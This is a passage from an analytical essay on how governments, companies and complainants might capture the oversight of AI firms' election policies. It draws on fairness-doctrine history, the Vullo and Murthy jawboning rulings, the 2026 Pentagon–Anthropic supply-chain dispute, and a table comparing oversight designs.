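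This case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. The White House acted in secret, the FCC changed its rules in a way that helped, and there is a record of intent. *Obama Is Wrong about the Fairness Doctrine* (Matzko 2022) quotes the leader of the Democratic operation describing its effect as "inhibiting the political activity of these Right Wing broadcasts". Harm to the public interest is the hardest part to prove, since listeners who heard a free reply may have been better informed.

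Matzko's two accounts warrant some caution because they are not independent of each other, and because he wrote one of them, with Samples, to argue against regulating the internet. He and Samples also exaggerate when they claim that in the 1960s the FCC enforced its strengthened rules "without exception" against stations with conservative programmes. In 1967 the FCC used the fairness doctrine to make stations that ran cigarette advertisements carry anti-smoking messages.

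Richard Nixon's staff learned from Kennedy's. In October 1969 Nixon told his staff 21 times to do something about unfair network coverage. His aide Jeb Magruder suggested monitoring broadcasts and filing complaints with the FCC, whose new chairman had run the Republican National Committee. Often a hint was enough. After private meetings, another aide, Charles Colson, reported that the network heads had been "accommodating, cordial and almost apologetic". Colson was writing to impress his superiors, but Samples and Matzko think the networks stayed submissive for a year or so.

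In late 1972 the White House proposed holding local stations responsible for bias in the networks' news when their licences came up for renewal. Newspapers and broadcasters attacked the plan, and the administration dropped it. Newspapers, which needed no licence, had resisted Nixon more than the networks had. AI companies need no licence either, but several of them want government contracts.

### When pressure becomes coercion

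*Jawboning* is informal government pressure on a private company to change what speech it allows. Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not threaten it into suppressing someone else's speech. The Supreme Court decided two cases about such pressure in 2024.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* concerned Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, who urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with gun groups after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. The NRA alleged that she also privately offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with such groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, was unconstitutional coercion. It considered Vullo's power over the company as well as her words, since a polite request from someone who can fine you may be a threat. Vullo did not have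 to pay damages, because an appeals court ruled in 2025 that the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts, many of them about covid-19. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing to sue. They hadn't shown that a particular official had caused a platform to restrict a particular plaintiff, or was likely to do so again. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts, and some had begun doing so before the officials contacted them. The Court therefore never decided whether the pressure was lawful.

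Together, these rulings protect AI companies better than they protect voters. If a White House official threatened to cancel OpenAI's contracts unless ChatGPT's answers became more favorable to the president's party, OpenAI could sue under *Vullo*. If OpenAI gave in instead, a voter who got the altered answers would face the obstacles in *Murthy*. She would have to discover the threat, tie it to the answers she got, and show that OpenAI had not changed the model for its own reasons. She would probably fail, because the product is private and OpenAI updates it all the time.

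The FTC chairman's letter to Google about Gmail's spam filter is a harder case. It resembles *Vullo* because he had the power to investigate Google and mentioned that he might. But regulators routinely warn companies about possible violations, and a rule against such warnings would stop them from doing their jobs. A court would need to decide whether he was enforcing consumer law or using it to win better treatment for his party's emails.

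### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The 2026 dispute over military use of Claude is the most serious attempt so far by an American administration to punish an AI company over its usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes it in detail. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The bans were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them or see what the military did with Claude.

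On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February, President Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission, complied with Trump's order within days.

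Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two procurement laws, and the courts reached conflicting results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued only that it could no longer trust the company. Lin noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior official had told Anthropic they were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, and that barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic went far beyond choosing a supplier. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from other companies.

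The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the label while the case went on, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In its order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court traced the label to a refusal by Anthropic. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the label, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

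On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work, even though Lin struck down the parallel designation. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would do so, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

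The government's supporters have a reasonable point about weapons. Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical military software creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. A general might understandably prefer a vendor with fewer conditions, even without believing that Anthropic would sabotage an operation. That is a reason for the military to change vendors, but a weak reason to stop the Treasury from using Claude.

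A president has no national security reason to control campaign emails, so courts would probably defer much less in a dispute over election rules. There is no sign that the Pentagon dispute affected Anthropic's election policy. But the disputed limits were part of a usage policy, as the election rules are, and the government that wanted them removed belongs to a party that was about to fight the midterms. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warned in its request for a rehearing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, and other companies could reach the same conclusion without telling anyone.

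Anthropic was also lucky that Trump and Hegseth had publicly attacked its ideology and rhetoric, which strengthened its claim that the government was punishing it for speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishment for speech. An administration that cancelled the same contracts with a bland letter about reliability would be much harder to beat in court.

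### Complaining to the referee

Organised complainants can capture an overseer without money or public office. Samples and Matzko give the example of Bob Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles whose radio attacks forced the city prosecutor, Lloyd Nix, to resign. When Shuler's licence came up for renewal, Nix volunteered as the complainant's lawyer. The Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, let him question the witnesses, which its own examiner normally did. Dozens of Shuler's enemies testified. The examiner still recommended renewal, but Nix's side appealed to the full commission, and Shuler lost his station.

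David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, publicly accused Anthropic of promoting liberal ideology and attempting "regulatory capture" (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*). The capture charge follows Stigler's theory, since an established company may welcome safety rules that start-ups can't afford to follow. Anthropic's support for stronger rules fits that theory, but it fits a sincere fear of AI equally well. Leading the Future's donors are also trying to shape regulation to suit themselves, by reducing it.

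The survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall somewhat supports the charge of ideology, but its evidence is stronger against OpenAI and xAI than against Anthropic.

Complaints from the left are mostly about money and power. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much the public despises the data centre boom. His group calls AI and cryptocurrency super PACs "corporate supremacist". Other critics suspected Meta of suppressing posts about the "No Kings" protests, and the Democratic National Committee objected to Google's plan to exempt campaign emails from spam filtering. Federal filings support much of what Public Citizen alleges about spending, but they don't cover how chatbots answer voters.

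Anthropic published its test of even-handedness in November 2025, soon after what Amodei called "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company. Fortune, which ran Roytburg's article, first misdescribed how the training had come about, then issued a correction saying that Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. Sacks's complaints may still have affected when Anthropic published the test and how much effort it made. By Carpenter and Moss's standard this isn't capture, because a model that serves both sides equally well has moved towards the public interest. But Anthropic's headline score doesn't show which side gained from the changes, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the model had become fairer or only more careful with conservatives.

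A complaint is dangerous when the complainant has power over the company. Sacks spoke for a government that buys AI, while Claypool can only generate publicity. In 1963 the Democrats held the power, and right-wing broadcasters suffered. Matzko notes that both parties have since tried to use the law that shields websites from liability for users' posts, Democrats to get more posts removed and Republicans to get fewer. An overseer that tried to placate both parties could not hold a stable position. It would do better to ignore the number of complaints and publish how many turned out to be right.

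### Comparing the designs

The table assumes a typical version of each design. The outside board, for example, resembles Meta's Oversight Board, and a party-balanced commission like the FEC enforces the equal-access rule.

| Design | Who appoints | Who pays | What it can see | What it can impose | Likeliest captor | Best safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company discretion | The company | The company | Everything | Any rule or suspension | The company's owners | Separate political spending from enforcement |
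| Regulator with a duty of balance | President and Senate | Taxpayers or industry fees | Whatever the law lets it demand | Orders and fines | Party in power | Ban complaints that officials file or organise |
| Procurement condition | Agency heads | Taxpayers | Vendors' documents and tests | Loss of contracts | Party in power | Fixed public test, no penalty beyond the contract |
| Equal-access rule | Both parties | Taxpayers | Prices, permissions, suspensions | Equal terms | The companies | Let campaigns sue if the commission ties |
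| Blanket ban | The company, or lawmakers | The company | Accounts and prompts | Refusal or suspension | Incumbents of both parties | Expiry date between elections |
| Outside board | The company, then the members | The company | What the company shows it | Rulings on single cases | The company | Joint funding fixed for a full election cycle |
| Published data | Nobody | The company | What the company releases | Bad publicity | Organised complainants | Format set in advance |

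When a company makes its own election rules, its owner already has control over them, as Musk showed with Grok. Governments can also press a company, but they have to make threats, which sometimes end up in court. A company could at least separate the people who decide its political spending from those who decide on campaigns' accounts.

Industry might also capture a regulator. Samples and Matzko found that early radio licensing favoured well-financed applicants with political connections. However, the party in power has more to gain than any company from influencing election rules, and it picks the regulator's leaders. The FCC's uneven warning to talk shows in 2026 illustrates the risk. Magarian's proposal to bar officials from filing fairness complaints would help only if it also covered groups that officials set up, since Kennedy's White House worked through a citizens' committee.

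Procurement conditions also let the party in power put pressure on AI companies, faster and with fewer procedures, as Anthropic discovered. In ordinary times the danger may come from the vendors instead, because they largely evaluate themselves under the "woke AI" guidance and can choose flattering tests. The party in power still seems more likely to capture the overseer, since it can decide when ordinary times are over. Lin's distinction between choosing a supplier and punishing a critic would make a good legal limit.

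A party-balanced commission protects an equal-access rule from the president's party, but a tied vote leaves things as they are, which benefits a company that has shut out a campaign. The company also holds the records that would prove unequal treatment. It would gain less from a tie if campaigns could then go to court.

A blanket ban favours incumbents because they have other ways to reach voters. When a company adopts one on its own, as Perplexity did, incumbents benefit by luck and nobody has captured anything. If Congress wrote the ban, its members would be restricting a tool that their challengers may need more than they do, and both parties would have a reason to vote for it. If the ban expired between elections, members would have to defend it in public to renew it.

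Meta's Oversight Board has kept criticising Meta despite reports of budget cuts, so funding a board doesn't guarantee a company favourable rulings. The greater risk is that the company sends the board fewer cases, withholds records or lets the funding lapse. Matzko, who wants such independent bodies to serve several platforms at once, points to the film ratings board that Hollywood studios created to head off government censorship. That board has lasted for decades, but independent film-makers have long accused it of going easier on the big studios that fund it, as Stigler would have predicted.

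Published data leaves nobody to bribe or threaten, but anyone can quote it selectively. A party whose campaigns received eight of twelve suspensions will publicise the ratio without mentioning how easily chance could produce it. Companies would also be selective if they could choose what to release, so someone else should set the format before the election, and it should include totals and margins of error.

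### Why capture may be manageable

Every arrangement in the table has someone most likely to capture it, including the one with no outside overseer, so the possibility of capture isn't a reason to prefer the current arrangement. The important differences are how much damage the captor could do and whether anyone would notice.

The record is also better than the worst episodes suggest. The FEC's Republicans joined its Democrats in dismissing the complaint about Gmail. Lin ruled against the president who had denounced Anthropic, and an unusual coalition supported the company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google among those who filed briefs for it. Nixon's licensing plan collapsed within months. The fairness doctrine was probably what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture for most of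 its life, with stronger episodes in the 1960s. Someone who thinks the doctrine did no good even in quiet years will disagree.

Overseers with different weaknesses can also check one another. A company that underfunded its outside board would still have to publish enforcement data, and a party that controlled a regulator would still have to persuade judges. This works only if the groups that capture the overseers want different things. AI companies and incumbents could easily agree on light rules for the companies and strict rules for the tools challengers use, and both AI networks already have allies in both parties.

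Outsiders can test an overseer for capture as well. Suppose it publishes every complaint with the complainant's party, and upholds 50% of one party's complaints and 30% of the other's. By the formula used earlier for wrongful blocks, about 90 complaints from each party would be enough to detect the gap. One party's complaints might be better, so somebody would have to reread a sample with the names removed to check whether that explains the difference.

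Laffont and Tirole's advice to lower the stakes fits election rules particularly well. If a mild slant in chatbots' answers shifts a typical Senate race by about 0.06 percentage points, an overseer doesn't need the power to shut a company down. It could restore suspended accounts, order equal terms and publish its findings. With so little power, it would hardly be worth capturing. But it would also be of little use against an owner who didn't care about bad publicity, and it would not stop a president from making threats through another agency, as the Pentagon's contractors and the Treasury's staff learned in February.
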